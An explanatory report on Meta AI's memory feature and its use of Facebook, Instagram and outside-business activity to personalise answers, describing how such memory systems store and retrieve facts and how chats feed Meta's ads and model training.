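# Meta AI's memory and its use of Facebook and Instagram activity

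## What did Meta announce, and when?

Meta AI is the general-purpose assistant that Meta builds into Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, where it appears in search bars, posts, group chats and private conversations. It also has its own app and website, and it runs on the camera glasses that Meta sells under the Ray-Ban and Oakley names. People type or speak to it, and it answers with text, speech or images. It uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives.

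On 27 January 2025, Meta announced two additions to Meta AI for users in the United States and Canada. The first, known as memory, would store some details from a person's one-to-one chats and use them in later conversations. The second would personalize answers using information Meta already had about the person from Facebook and Instagram, such as their home location or recently viewed videos. This personalization can work even if the person has never told the assistant anything.

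### Who uses Meta AI

The most recent monthly total is from October 2025, when Meta (2025) said that more than 1 billion people were using the assistant. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told shareholders earlier that year that it had 1 billion monthly users. TechCrunch's *Meta AI now has 1B monthly active users* noted that this was double the 500 million of September 2024. The assistant probably grew so fast partly because it is built into apps that people already open. eNCA's *Meta AI bot used a billion times monthly* cautioned that nobody outside the company could tell how many of the billion had sought out the chatbot.

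On its July earnings call, Meta (2026) reported that the number of people using the assistant each day had risen 60% since the company rebuilt Meta AI and moved it to a new model. This doesn't give a monthly total, so a billion people a month remains the working figure, though it is probably low by now. Use could still grow well beyond that, since Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion people a day, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026).

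None of these totals shows how many people Meta AI has stored memories about. The United States and Canada together have fewer than 400 million people, so most of the billion must live outside the area the January 2025 announcement covered.

### From Llama to Muse Spark

When Meta announced the two features, the assistant ran on a model from Llama, a family of models that Meta released between 2023 and 2025. Llama models were "open weight", meaning that anyone could download, modify and run them on their own equipment.

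Meta released the successor, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta Superintelligence Labs had spent nine months rebuilding the company's AI systems and had deliberately kept this first model small and fast. It was available immediately in the Meta AI app and on the website, and Meta planned to bring it to its other apps and glasses within weeks. Users could choose between instant answers and a mode that reasons for longer. The assistant could also split a job into parts and work on them at the same time. For a family trip to Florida, one part of the system might draft the itinerary while another compares Orlando with the Keys.

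Muse Spark was also more closed than Llama. Fortune (2026) noted in April that few people would be able to use it outside Meta's own products. Meta widened access somewhat in July, when it released version 1.1 and let developers use the model through an API (Fortune, 2026).

A company can replace an assistant's model without changing its memory feature or the saved memories. Assistants like Meta AI generally store memories as text outside the model and add them to the model's input when someone asks a question.

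Meta has since given the name Muse to several other products, which makes coverage from late 2026 easy to misread. The product called simply Muse is a personal agent, software that answers questions and also carries out tasks in the background, and it keeps its own, far more detailed memory. Its launch post, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), is dated 8 September 2026, although Veiga put the launch in August. Veiga reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the agent by 21 October, a figure that doesn't measure use of Meta AI.

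Meta presented Muse Wonder, a pair of newer models for agents, on 12 October in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026). The models have a feature called Active Memory, which helps an agent keep context and get through longer tasks, according to Keverenge's *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026). This feature is different from the store of personal details that Meta announced in January 2025.

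### Memory of one-to-one chats

Meta made its 2025 announcement in *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant*. The company had begun gradually rolling out memory at the end of 2024, in one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger. In January 2025, it extended the feature to Meta AI on Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp, for iPhones and Android phones in the United States and Canada.

Users can tell Meta AI to remember a detail, such as that they love to travel. The assistant can also pick up details on its own during a conversation. In Meta's example, a user asks for breakfast ideas, Meta AI suggests an omelette or a frittata, and the user replies that they are vegan. The assistant stores that fact and applies it the next time the user wants a recipe.

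In the breakfast example, the user mentions a diet to get a better breakfast, and the assistant saves it automatically. Nothing in the exchange requires the user to consider that the detail is going into a lasting record. Meta said the assistant would remember things only from one-to-one conversations, not group chats, and that users could delete its memories at any time. But the company referred only to "certain details" and did not list the kinds of facts the assistant would or would not store.

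### Personalization from account and activity

The other feature came to Facebook, Messenger and Instagram, again only in the United States and Canada. Meta presented it as an extension of its familiar use of AI to choose the posts and videos in people's feeds. The assistant would now tailor its answers in a similar way.

Here Meta's example is a parent who asks for something fun to do with the family at the weekend. Meta AI might suggest tickets for a country music show at the local arena and a table at a nearby brunch spot. To get there it combines:

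- the home location in the user's Facebook profile;
- the user's recent views of reels, Facebook and Instagram's short videos, in which country artists perform;
- a memory that the user has a partner and two young children.

Only the family details came from a chat with the assistant. The user had given Facebook the home location for a profile, possibly years earlier. The user never stated a taste for country music, which the assistant inferred from Meta's record of what the person watched. TechRadar's *Meta AI is now the friend that remembers everything about you* made a similar point, that Meta had personalized recommendations for years but the assistant could now combine chat history, profile and viewing habits in one answer.

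The example also shows that the two features work together, even though Meta announced them for different sets of apps.

| App | Memory of one-to-one chats | Personalization from account and activity |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Yes | Yes |
| Messenger | Yes | Yes |
| WhatsApp | Yes | Not announced |
| Instagram | Not announced | Yes |

*Scope in the United States and Canada, January 2025.*

The WhatsApp row matters because people use Meta AI most on WhatsApp, as Zuckerberg told investors in July 2026. In January 2025, Meta promised WhatsApp users that the assistant would remember their chats, but did not promise that it would draw on their Facebook and Instagram activity.

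### The date, and what happened in May 2026

Meta published its announcement on 27 January 2025, the day before Srinivasaragavan (2025) reported it in *Meta AI can now remember details from your chats*. Copies circulating in 2026 make the story look new. For example, another website carries Roth's January 2025 report for The Verge, *Meta AI will use its ‘memory’ to provide better recommendations*, under the words "Latest Updates 2026".

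On 12 May 2026, Meta updated its Muse Spark post with news about the assistant. Voice conversations became faster, and users could interrupt or change language partway through. Shopping mode began to search Facebook Marketplace, Meta's service for local buying and selling, as well as the rest of the internet. Muse Spark also began rolling out to Meta's glasses, WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads, Meta's app for short text posts.

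The update did not change Meta AI's memory or its use of account or activity data, so neither feature dates from May 2026. The most closely related item is a test of "side chats", in which someone in a group conversation taps an icon and gets a private answer that takes the group's current discussion into account. Meta did not say that Meta AI would remember any of that discussion afterwards, so the 2025 rule against memories from group chats still applied.

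### Why Meta wanted an assistant that knows its user

Meta explained in January 2025 that it expected Meta AI to become the most used assistant and wanted to make it one of the most personalized, with answers relevant to the person asking.

Part of the motive was surely competition. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini already had memory features, as Srinivasaragavan noted, so remembering a user's diet only matched what rivals offered. Meta could add years of activity from its social networks. It also had some reason to think personalization would benefit the company, because Zuckerberg had credited better AI recommendations with raising the time people spent on Facebook by 8% and on Instagram by 6% in 2024. Those figures are for feeds, though, and don't easily apply to an assistant. Longer scrolling may be a fair sign that a feed suits its reader, but someone who asks an assistant a question may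 be best served by getting a good answer quickly.

Meta's ambitions for personalised AI grew after January 2025. In a letter of 30 July 2025, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg set out the aim of giving everyone their own AI that would exceed human abilities. He argued that the most useful kind would be one "that knows us deeply" and understands its user's goals. The Muse Spark post of April 2026 likewise promised an AI that understands a person's world "because it is built on it".

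By August 2026 Zuckerberg was describing an agent that monitors his sleep, watches him train and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. In *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, Osmonbekov (2026) asked Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, about the essay. Turkle called it "a dystopian view of a human future" and asked what the AI was doing that a loving father would not want to do himself. She was judging the agent Zuckerberg imagined, and it would be a stretch to apply her criticism to an assistant that remembers a diet. But her criticism does bear on the premise behind both products, that an AI becomes more useful as it learns more about someone's life.

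Meta also has a business reason, which it left out of its January 2025 post. Advertising brought in $59.4 billion of the company's $60.8 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. When Zuckerberg told shareholders about the billion users, he said that Meta would improve the assistant first and build a business around it later, perhaps with paid recommendations or a subscription. Soon afterwards, on 1 October 2025, Meta announced that it would use conversations with Meta AI to help determine which ads and recommendations people see (Roytburg, 2025). Meta therefore gains from knowing its users better whether or not the assistant's answers improve, though this doesn't show that its wish to be useful was insincere.

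### Main steps, late 2024 to December 2026

- **Late 2024:** Meta begins a gradual rollout of memory in one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger.
- **27 January 2025:** Meta announces memory and activity-based personalization for the United States and Canada.
- **30 July 2025:** Zuckerberg publishes his letter on personal superintelligence.
- **1 October 2025:** Meta announces that conversations with its AI will help select content and ads.
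- **16 December 2025:** The change to content and ads takes effect.
- **8 April 2026:** Muse Spark takes over as the model behind the Meta AI app and website.
- **12 May 2026:** Meta adds voice and shopping features and starts bringing Muse Spark to its other apps.
- **July 2026:** Meta releases Muse Spark 1.1.
- **8 September 2026:** Meta launches Muse, its personal agent.
- **12 October 2026:** Meta releases the Muse Wonder models for agents.
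- **7 December 2026:** Meta announces Muse for the European Union, in Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026).

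## How does the assistant remember a detail from a chat?

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Training sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces, and answering a question doesn't change them. Apart from its parameters, the model has only its context, the text the app gives it each time it responds. It can refer to earlier messages in a chat only because the app sends them again with each new one. A new chat's context doesn't include those messages.

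An assistant with memory needs extra software that saves some text and puts it back into the context later. Meta also trains on people's chats, as the Washington Post columnist Fowler (2025) reported in a review of the Meta AI app, but that is a separate process. Training changes a future model for everyone who uses it, so it would be a poor way to keep track of a detail about one person, such as their diet. A memory belongs to one account, and the software can change or remove it at any time.

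### What Meta has disclosed

Meta mostly describes what users see when the assistant remembers a detail. Its help page for the Meta AI app and website, *Remember details about you on Meta AI*, advises people to begin with a word like "Remember" or "Save", as in "Remember that I'm vegan." The assistant can also save details unprompted. In either case, "Memory updated" appears after the user's message, and tapping it opens a list of the saved details. For certain topics, the assistant may save a detail only if the user explicitly asks, though the page doesn't name these topics. The assistant won't save inappropriate or unsafe details, and it tells the user when it refuses a request for that reason.

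A detail that the user asks the assistant to keep is usually more reliable than one it saves unasked, because the user has chosen the fact and knows it is recorded. Otherwise, the software has to infer whether a remark is true of the user, will stay true and will matter later. The notice lets the user catch a mistake, but only after the assistant has saved it.

Fowler's review shows how such guesses can go wrong. After he chatted with the app about sensitive subjects, he found a Memory file that recorded an interest in payday loans, tax evasion law, divorce, child custody and natural fertility methods. Meta said it tries to keep sensitive topics out of the file. The entries were also poor evidence about Fowler, because he had raised the subjects only to test the app. That was in May 2025, and Meta may have tightened its rules since.

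Meta has not published the format of the assistant's saved records, the method for choosing which ones to use in an answer, or the instructions that determine what it saves. Researchers who build similar systems often publish their instructions in full, and these are similar enough to give a fair idea of how such a feature works. Meta's version could differ at any step.

### From an omelette to a recipe

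Suppose the vegan user in Meta's breakfast example opens a new chat three weeks after the omelette suggestion and asks for a quick dinner with mushrooms.

During the breakfast chat or soon after it, the software passes the user's messages to a language model with instructions to pick out details worth keeping. *ETAMem* (2026), for example, prompts the model to ignore chit-chat and filler. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of how well agents remember the people they work with, instructs annotators to also count lasting facts mentioned in passing, so someone who refers to "my home monitor" has revealed that they use one. "I'm vegan" is an easy case by these standards because it describes the user and is likely to affect many later answers.

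The omelette should not go into the record because the assistant suggested it, but a careless system could save it as something the user likes. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) includes instructions for Mem0, software that gives assistants a memory, that guard against this mistake by allowing details only from the user's messages. The same instructions list emotional states, family planning and mental health among the details to save, although Meta says it tries to leave out this sort of material. What an assistant remembers therefore depends heavily on about a page of plain-language instructions, which a company can rewrite at any time.

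Next, the model turns the remark into a record. "I'm vegan" makes sense in the breakfast chat, but a database record has to identify who "I" is. The prompt in *HERO* (2026) instructs the model to write one fact at a time, in the third person, as a sentence readers could understand without seeing the conversation. *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) adds labels for the speaker, the tense and how certain the statement is, along with the messages it came from. For the vegan user, the result might look like this:

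| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | D-017 |
| Detail | The user is vegan. |
| Kind | Lasting trait |
| Certainty | Certain |
| Background | Mentioned after the assistant suggested an omelette or a frittata |
| Source | The user's own message, 3 March |
| How saved | Picked up without a request |

*An illustrative record, combining fields of the kind found in published systems. Meta has not published its format.*

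The software then stores the record under the user's account. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes a typical system, which compares each incoming fact with those already stored. It adds the fact if it is new and otherwise updates the existing record, so a second mention of the diet shouldn't create a second entry. Once 50 new facts accumulate, a language model merges those that are similar in meaning and close in time. To limit cost, this system updates its memory only once every few sessions. Meta AI seems to save at least some records immediately, since the "Memory updated" notice appears right after the message.

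Three weeks later, the question about mushrooms arrives and the system has to find the records that bear on it. The usual method converts the question and each record into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *q* is the list for the question and *m* the list for a record, a common measure of how close they are is the cosine of the angle between them:

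similarity = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| × |*m*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the length of each list. A score near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, and a score near 0 means they are mostly unrelated. The system takes the few records with the highest scores. For a request about dinner, "The user is vegan" should score high, well above "The user is learning Portuguese".

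Searching by similarity works less well when a detail matters for a reason the question doesn't mention. Someone who asks for help preparing for a long flight may need to order a vegan meal in advance, but the request doesn't mention food. *ContextFact* (2026) tries to solve part of this problem by linking facts that mention the same people or things. A question about dinner with Sam might retrieve a record of where Sam works, which could then lead to a linked record of Sam's nut allergy.

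The software now adds the chosen records to the context, next to the question.

| Part of the context | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| General instructions | Answer helpfully. Use saved details only where they are relevant. |
| Saved details | The user is vegan (saved 3 March). The user usually cooks for two. |
| New question | What can I make for dinner with mushrooms in 20 minutes? |

*An illustrative context. Meta has not published the one that Meta AI uses, which is surely much longer.*

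Finally, the model generates its answer from all of this text. The word "vegan" makes it less likely to suggest a stroganoff with sour cream and more likely to suggest a mushroom and lentil ragù. Meta's help page says that if the assistant remembers that someone likes a type of food, it will use those flavors more often in recipes.

Nothing at this last step guarantees that the model will use the saved detail, which is only one line in a longer text. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in agents that carry out long tasks. An agent may find a requirement early on and violate it later, even though the requirement is still in its context. The team worked at Meta, but it studied agents that run computer commands and handle customer service requests, so the finding applies only loosely to a short recipe chat. Still, it shows that a system can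 save a fact correctly, find it again and give it to the model, and the model can still fail to use it in the answer.

### Fact lists, chat search and rewritten profiles

The system assumed in the walk-through stores separate facts and searches them. A simpler system can skip the search and include a short list of facts with every question. A system can also store and search the past chats themselves, or keep a summary of the user that a model rewrites as new information comes in.

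| Design | Context length | Freshness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of facts, always supplied | Grows with the list, on every question | A new fact counts at once, but so does an old one until someone changes it | The search can't miss a fact, though the list may omit the reasons behind it |
| Search over past chats | Only the passages found | Recent chats are available as soon as the system indexes them, alongside older ones that contradict them | Keeps the original wording, but the search may miss the right passage |
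| Rewritten summary profile | Stays roughly constant | Lags until the next rewrite | Each rewrite can drop, blur or invent details |

Models process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. As a rough example, sixty saved facts of 15 tokens each come to 900 tokens, which a modern model can easily process, while two hundred past chats of 1,500 tokens each come to 300,000. Supplying every chat would avoid the risk of a failed search, but the model would then have to process as much text as several novels contain, even for a simple request like a dinner suggestion. A search that returns five passages of 300 tokens each adds only 1,500.

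For a few dozen facts, supplying the whole list every time is hard to beat on cost. But most of the vegan user's list would be useless for a question about tax or a request to rewrite an email. Wu and colleagues warn that too much remembered material adds delay, uses tokens and can distract an agent from its work. These problems get worse as the list grows, and at some point the designer has to add a search or shorten the list.

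Searching past chats can recover details that a short saved fact leaves out. If a user explained in March that they had given up animal products after reading about dairy farming, the chat includes the reason too. But conversations often include phrases like "last week" and "that place", which are hard to search for. *From Sight to Insight* (Dong, 2025), a talk by a researcher at Meta's Reality Labs, addressed this problem for glasses that remember what their wearer has seen. If the wearer asks which restaurant they saw last Thursday, for example, the system rewrites the question to make the time and place explicit before it searches. It also adds descriptions to saved images beforehand so that they are easier to find. The talk did not represent Meta's views, and it was more about pictures than chats.

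A rewritten profile is compact and can combine facts from many conversations, for instance by noting that the user has asked for five vegan recipes since March. But if the model works from its own earlier summary, it can lose some detail with each rewrite. The aggregation prompt in *Learning User-Aware Recall* is meant to prevent this by telling the model to go back to all the individual memories and write complete lists with exact counts and dates, without the word "various". It also forbids claims about personality, which a summarizing model could easily add to a record of someone's habits. Each rewrite takes more computation because the model has to go through the individual facts again.

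A system can also combine these designs. *Thinking Ahead* keeps full conversation logs to draw facts from, but searches only the facts. Meta AI appears to combine designs too. Users can open a list of saved details, and Fowler found that the app also kept a transcript or recording of every conversation. Meta warns in a help page that the assistant may still refer to a deleted detail if the user has recently chatted about it. The most likely explanation is that recent chats can enter the context separately from the saved list. It is unknown whether Meta AI supplies the whole list with every question or searches it first.

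### Active Memory in Muse Wonder

Meta has put more emphasis on selection in its newer models for agents. *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta's 12 October announcement, defines Active Memory as carrying important context about a person across conversations and "actively retrieving the details relevant to the task at hand." It says that models need to recognize when earlier information becomes relevant. Meta doesn't describe the mechanism, so this is a guess, but it could mean that the model itself determines when to look something up, while in a simpler system other software picks the records before the model starts.

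The paper by Wu and colleagues, released three months earlier, shows one way to build something like this. They ran a separate memory agent alongside the agent doing the work. At fixed intervals, the memory agent reviews the recent steps and edits a store of short records. Each record has its own identifier, which lets the memory agent delete outdated ones. The memory agent then decides whether to give the working agent a reminder. In their tests, selective reminders worked better than constant ones or an ordinary search. It is unclear whether Active Memory uses any of this.

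In October Meta offered Muse Wonder to developers and in its coding product, and said it would soon use the model in Muse, starting with subscribers. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Active Memory had changed how Meta AI handles a saved diet.

### Old facts and other people's facts

If the user in the breakfast example starts eating fish in June and tells the assistant, a good system will find the old record, "The user is vegan," and update it. A worse one will add "The user eats fish" and leave the old record in place, so a later search could return either or both. Dates on the records would at least let the model prefer the newer one.

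If the user never mentions the change, the assistant has no direct way to detect it and will keep suggesting vegan recipes. Because the recipes look normal, the user may not realize that an old remark prompted them. The user may even cook a few, which could seem to confirm that the record is right.

Better records can prevent some of these errors. *HERO* separates lasting traits from temporary states, such as being injured or feeling anxious about exams. "I'm vegan this month" is a temporary state, and *Learning User-Aware Recall* would have the model replace "this month" with the actual dates so that the record is still accurate later. *ContextFact* also stores a fact's reasons or outcome with it, even if the user gave them many messages apart. If the record says "The user is avoiding animal products until a blood test in April" instead of "The user is vegan," the assistant can suggest the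 same dinner in March but has a reason to check in May whether the diet has changed.

The assistant also has to record whom a detail is about. Someone might write that their sister is visiting on Saturday, that she's vegan, and that they need an idea for lunch. The correct record is that the user's sister is vegan. *ETAMem* tells the model to replace pronouns with names, which helps keep it from taking "she" to mean the user, and *DyadMem* separates the user's own profile from facts about other people. Even a correct record stores a fact about the sister in someone else's account, and Meta's agent Muse does this on a much larger scale.

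An assistant can also save only that the user discussed vegan cooking, without mentioning the sister. *ETAMem* has a rule like this for messages that mainly set a task. This is safer when the model can't determine whose diet it is, but the assistant won't have a record of the sister's diet the next time she visits.

Meta AI has made at least one mistake of this kind. Miranda Bogen, who studies AI personalization at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Fowler that the chatbot inferred she was a parent after she mentioned baby bottles. People also buy baby bottles for friends and relatives, and a researcher may mention them to test the chatbot. Bogen worried that the chatbot could use such assumptions to steer people with advice based on information they wouldn't want it to use.

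A true, up-to-date record can still lead to a bad answer. If the vegan user asks how to roast a chicken for their father-in-law, a similarity search will almost certainly find the record, because both texts are about food. The right response is a recipe for roast chicken, perhaps with a vegan side dish for the cook. To give that response, the model has to treat the record as describing the user, not the father-in-law.

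## What data passes between the assistant and Meta's other services?

When Meta introduced its first generative AI features in 2023, it told users that the AI might keep details from a chat to give more relevant answers "in that conversation". Information from Facebook, Instagram and outside companies now affects the assistant's answers. Chats with the assistant also affect which posts and ads people see, and Meta uses the chats to train its models.

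| Source of the data | Use | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram profiles and activity | Meta AI's answers | Announced 27 January 2025 for the US and Canada |
| Purchases, games and other activity that outside businesses report | Feeds and Meta AI's answers, as well as ads | July 2026 in the US and some other countries |
| Chats with Meta AI | Recommended content and ads | 16 December 2025 in most regions |
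| Chats with Meta AI | Training Meta's models | Ongoing, with no single start date |

*Main flows of data to and from Meta AI, as of December 2026.*

### From Facebook and Instagram to the assistant

In its January 2025 post, Meta mentioned only a home location and recently viewed reels, and it offered both as examples. On a help page for the Meta AI app and website, Meta gives a fuller list of what it uses to personalize answers:

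- location, which Meta works out from device settings or from activity across its products;
- age and gender, from the user's profile;
- interests, which Meta infers from the types of content and ads the user views or interacts with, and from how they interact with them.

Meta's privacy policy allows for much more. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, compares the December 2025 policy with the version that took effect on 23 July 2026. Both versions have a single list of the data Meta may use to personalize feeds, ads and its AI features. The list includes posts and comments, hashtags, purchases, friends and followers, the time and length of a person's activity, and whether the app is open in the foreground.

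The July version added message metadata, such as when someone sent a message. The text of messages between people isn't on the personalization list, but it is on a separate list of data that Meta may use to provide and improve its products where the law allows.

Meta says it "could" use the data in these lists, depending on the person's circumstances. That doesn't show that the assistant checks someone's friends list before it recommends a restaurant. The policy is best read as describing the most data Meta might use, and the help page is probably closer to what the assistant uses in an ordinary answer.

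Someone who has used Instagram for years may have watched tens of thousands of videos, far too many to include in the context of every question. Meta hasn't published its method, but its software presumably reduces them to something short, such as a note that the user likes live country music. The systems that choose posts and videos for people's feeds already estimate such interests, so the assistant may use their results.

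An inferred interest is harder to check than a saved memory such as "The user is vegan", which comes from a sentence the user wrote. An inferred interest in country music may come from a few hundred small actions that the user didn't mean as statements about their taste.

### The family weekend, piece by piece

In Meta's example of the parent planning a family weekend, each part of the suggestion depends mainly on a different source.

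| Part of the answer | Likely source | What might happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| A family outing this weekend | The question | The assistant would have nothing to plan |
| The local arena and a local brunch spot | Home location in the Facebook profile | It would have to ask where the family lives or use the phone's location |
| Country music | Reels the parent recently viewed | It might suggest a different concert, or a zoo |
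| Something for two adults and two young children | Memory of an earlier chat | It might suggest a late show or a table for two |
| An event with tickets on sale | Probably a live search | It might suggest a show that doesn't exist |

*The first and last rows are inferences. Meta names only the profile, the reels and the memory.*

The reels are weaker evidence than the profile or the memory, which probably record things the parent stated. People watch videos of performers they don't especially like, or watch because a friend sent the link. Meta's systems also chose many of those reels, so the parent's viewing partly reflects what the feed offered. Even if the parent loves country music, the assistant is applying one person's taste to an outing for four, and the example doesn't indicate what the partner or the children enjoy.

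The suggestion could still be good. If the guess about music is wrong, the parent loses a few seconds asking for something else. The same kind of inference would matter more in an answer about money or health, where the user might not realize that viewing habits had affected the advice.

### From outside businesses to the assistant

On 9 June 2026, Meta announced in *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* that it would also personalize feeds and AI answers with information from other companies, such as the games people play and the purchases they make on other websites. According to Neowin's *Meta will now use data from outside businesses to personalize AI responses*, the change began in July in the US and some other countries, but Meta left out Europe, the UK and several other places at launch.

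When someone buys a tent from an online shop, the shop may report the purchase to Meta through the Meta Pixel, code on its web pages that reports what visitors do there. It may also use the Conversions API, which sends similar reports directly from the shop's own systems. Thousands of apps and websites use these tools to report product views, searches, purchases and sign-ups, according to iGeeksBlog's *Meta has been tracking your activity across other apps and websites*.

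Meta then has to work out who made the purchase. *Website Custom Audiences*, Meta's documentation for advertisers, recommends that businesses using the Conversions API include their own identifier for each customer, which helps Meta match more reports to people. It also covers mobile apps and offline activity, so businesses can report purchases made in physical shops too.

Meta can receive game activity in much the same way. A developer builds Meta's tools into a game, and the game sends Meta data about events such as purchases. An older Instagram help page lists the makers of apps and games among the partners that send Instagram activity data, along with banks, credit card providers and insurers.

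Businesses can also send Meta lists of their customers, such as everyone who has signed up for a shop's emails (The Hacker News, 2026). Meta uses these lists to show people relevant ads. Meta's June announcement discusses activity such as purchases but doesn't mention using customer lists in AI answers.

The shop decides whether to send any of this. Shopify's *Facebook data sharing*, a guide for shops that use its software, describes data sharing as a choice and advises them to tell customers about it. The person buying the tent may never read that notice, and it may date from when Meta used the data mainly for ads. eWEEK's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026) warned businesses of this and advised them to check whether their notices cover the new uses.

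Before the change, buying a tent could lead to an ad for a sleeping bag. Emil Vazquez, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that the company had previously tailored other content using only activity in its own apps, such as likes, views and follows, according to Slashdot's *Meta Will Use Your Activity On Other Websites To Personalize Your Feeds* (2026). Now the purchase could also lead to reels about camping, an example Meta gave. Meta gave no example of an AI answer, but the assistant might suggest a campsite when the buyer asks what to do with a free weekend.

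A purchase could probably affect an answer indirectly even before July 2026, because Meta was already using purchases to choose ads, and it counts the ads a person views or taps as evidence of their interests. The June change let purchases affect answers directly.

### Why "no new data" can still mean a new use

Meta stressed that the update involved no new data collection, but it did change how Meta can use the data. The shop sends the same report about the tent as it did in May. Meta previously used that report for ads, and can now also use it for the feed and the assistant.

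The new use matters partly because it is harder to notice. Facebook and Instagram label ads as sponsored, and many people have learned to suspect that an ad for camping gear is based on something they bought. But when the assistant includes a campsite in a list of weekend ideas, it looks like ordinary advice. Someone who bought a tent as a wedding present for a friend may have no idea why the assistant is suggesting camping.

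Meta's assurance also applies only to the June update. Six months earlier, Facebook had revised its privacy policy to cover more information about people's use of other companies' products, online and in person. Naidu (2025) described that revision in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Some of the new wording may only describe existing practice more fully, but the June statement alone is not enough to compare Meta's data collection in mid-2026 with that of a year earlier.

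Users can refuse personalization based on their activity outside Meta's apps. Meta then uses their activity within its apps instead, but businesses can keep sending it data about what they do elsewhere.

### From the assistant to feeds and ads

Data also passes from the assistant to Meta's other services. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to help choose the posts, reels and ads they see, a change it announced on 1 October 2025. It applied the change in most regions, but not at first in the EU, the UK or South Korea, as Tech.co's *Meta Will Start Using Your AI Chats to Target Ads at You* reported.

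Meta gives the example of someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking. Meta may conclude that the person is interested in hiking, just as it would if they had liked a page about it. They might then see recommendations for hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for hiking boots.

But a chat can reveal much more than a like. Someone might ask the assistant to plan a first three-day hike in Scotland in May, on a tight budget and with an elderly dog. That one message reveals a destination, a month, a level of experience, a rough idea of the person's finances and a pet. In Meta's example, the chat reveals only a general interest in hiking. When Meta announced the change, the marketing news site PPC Land noted that the company hadn't disclosed how heavily it would weigh chats against other signals, or how long it would use them for personalization.

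The change covers more than the chatbot, because the policy's term "AI at Meta" also includes Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, and the AI features on Ray-Ban glasses, according to Gizmodo. The interactions Meta collects include prompts, the AI's responses, requested actions and feedback, Naidu found. Meta also collects what other people tell the AI about a user. If a woman asks Meta AI for a vegan lunch for her brother, Meta may record something about him that he never told it. It is unclear whether that could affect his feed or ads.

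### Topics that Meta keeps out of ads

Meta says it doesn't use conversations about these topics to show people ads:

- religious views;
- sexual orientation;
- political views;
- health;
- racial or ethnic origin;
- philosophical beliefs;
- trade union membership.

This promise covers only ads. Under the policy text that ConductAtlas archived, Meta may use specially protected information that people choose to provide to personalize features and content, but not ads. So a conversation about an illness shouldn't lead to an ad for a treatment, but it could still affect recommended posts. Some people would find unexpected videos about their illness just as unwelcome as an ad, particularly if someone else could see their screen.

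The list also leaves out subjects that many people would consider private, such as debt and divorce. Both came up in the Memory file that Fowler found after testing the Meta AI app.

To keep the promise, Meta also has to recognize which conversations are sensitive. A question about chemotherapy is clearly about health, but a request for gluten-free recipes could come from someone with coeliac disease or someone expecting a guest. Meta told Japanese officials that it uses AI to detect sensitive information in its advertising systems, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026). Any automatic system will misjudge some borderline cases, and neither Meta's post nor the Japanese report gives an error rate.

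The officials belonged to a working group at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which asked four large companies how they handle user data. Meta answered that it uses Meta AI chats for ads when the user is 18 or over. The October 2025 post did not mention an age limit. Meta also said it showed no ads inside the assistant.

### WhatsApp and Accounts Center

Accounts Center, Meta's tool for linking a person's accounts, partly determines whether a chat on one Meta app can affect another. Meta uses information, including chats with Meta AI, across the accounts linked there. If someone has linked Facebook and Instagram, a question to the assistant on Instagram could change what they see on Facebook.

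The same rule applies to WhatsApp. If a user hasn't linked their WhatsApp account, Meta won't use their WhatsApp conversations with the assistant to personalize their other accounts. This limit matters because people use Meta AI most on WhatsApp. For example, someone who has never linked the accounts can ask the assistant about hiking on WhatsApp without getting boot ads on Instagram as a result.

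If people link their accounts, the policy provides for Meta to share information from its other products with WhatsApp, as well as the other way around. People may link accounts for a convenience unrelated to AI and forget they did so by the time they ask the assistant a personal question.

The promise covers personalization across different accounts. It doesn't cover training or the use of a WhatsApp chat within WhatsApp.

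### When one flow feeds another

Meta announced these uses at different times, but a single fact can pass through several of them. For example, the shop reports the purchase of the tent that was bought as a wedding present, and camping reels start to appear in the buyer's feed. The buyer watches a couple of them and later asks the assistant for weekend ideas. It suggests a campsite, and the buyer asks out of curiosity what the site costs. Meta can now count that conversation as a sign of interest in camping and show more camping ads.

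By this point Meta has a purchase, several video views and a chat that all seem to support the same conclusion, but the views and the chat happened largely because Meta had already acted on the purchase. A well-designed system would give less weight to interest prompted by its own suggestions. Meta may well do this, since advertisers don't want to pay to reach people who will never buy, but it hasn't described how it handles such cases in the assistant.

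### Do chats train Meta's models?

On a page about its training data, Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features as a source, along with public posts from Facebook and Instagram, publicly available and licensed data, and synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Meta gives no single start date for the data because it adds material continuously.

Meta acknowledges that these datasets may include names and other details that people provide in chats. It says it cleans the data, removes duplicates and de-identifies "certain data", which is not a promise to remove every personal detail. In 2023, Meta also said it trained its models to limit the chance of one person's private information appearing in an answer to someone else.

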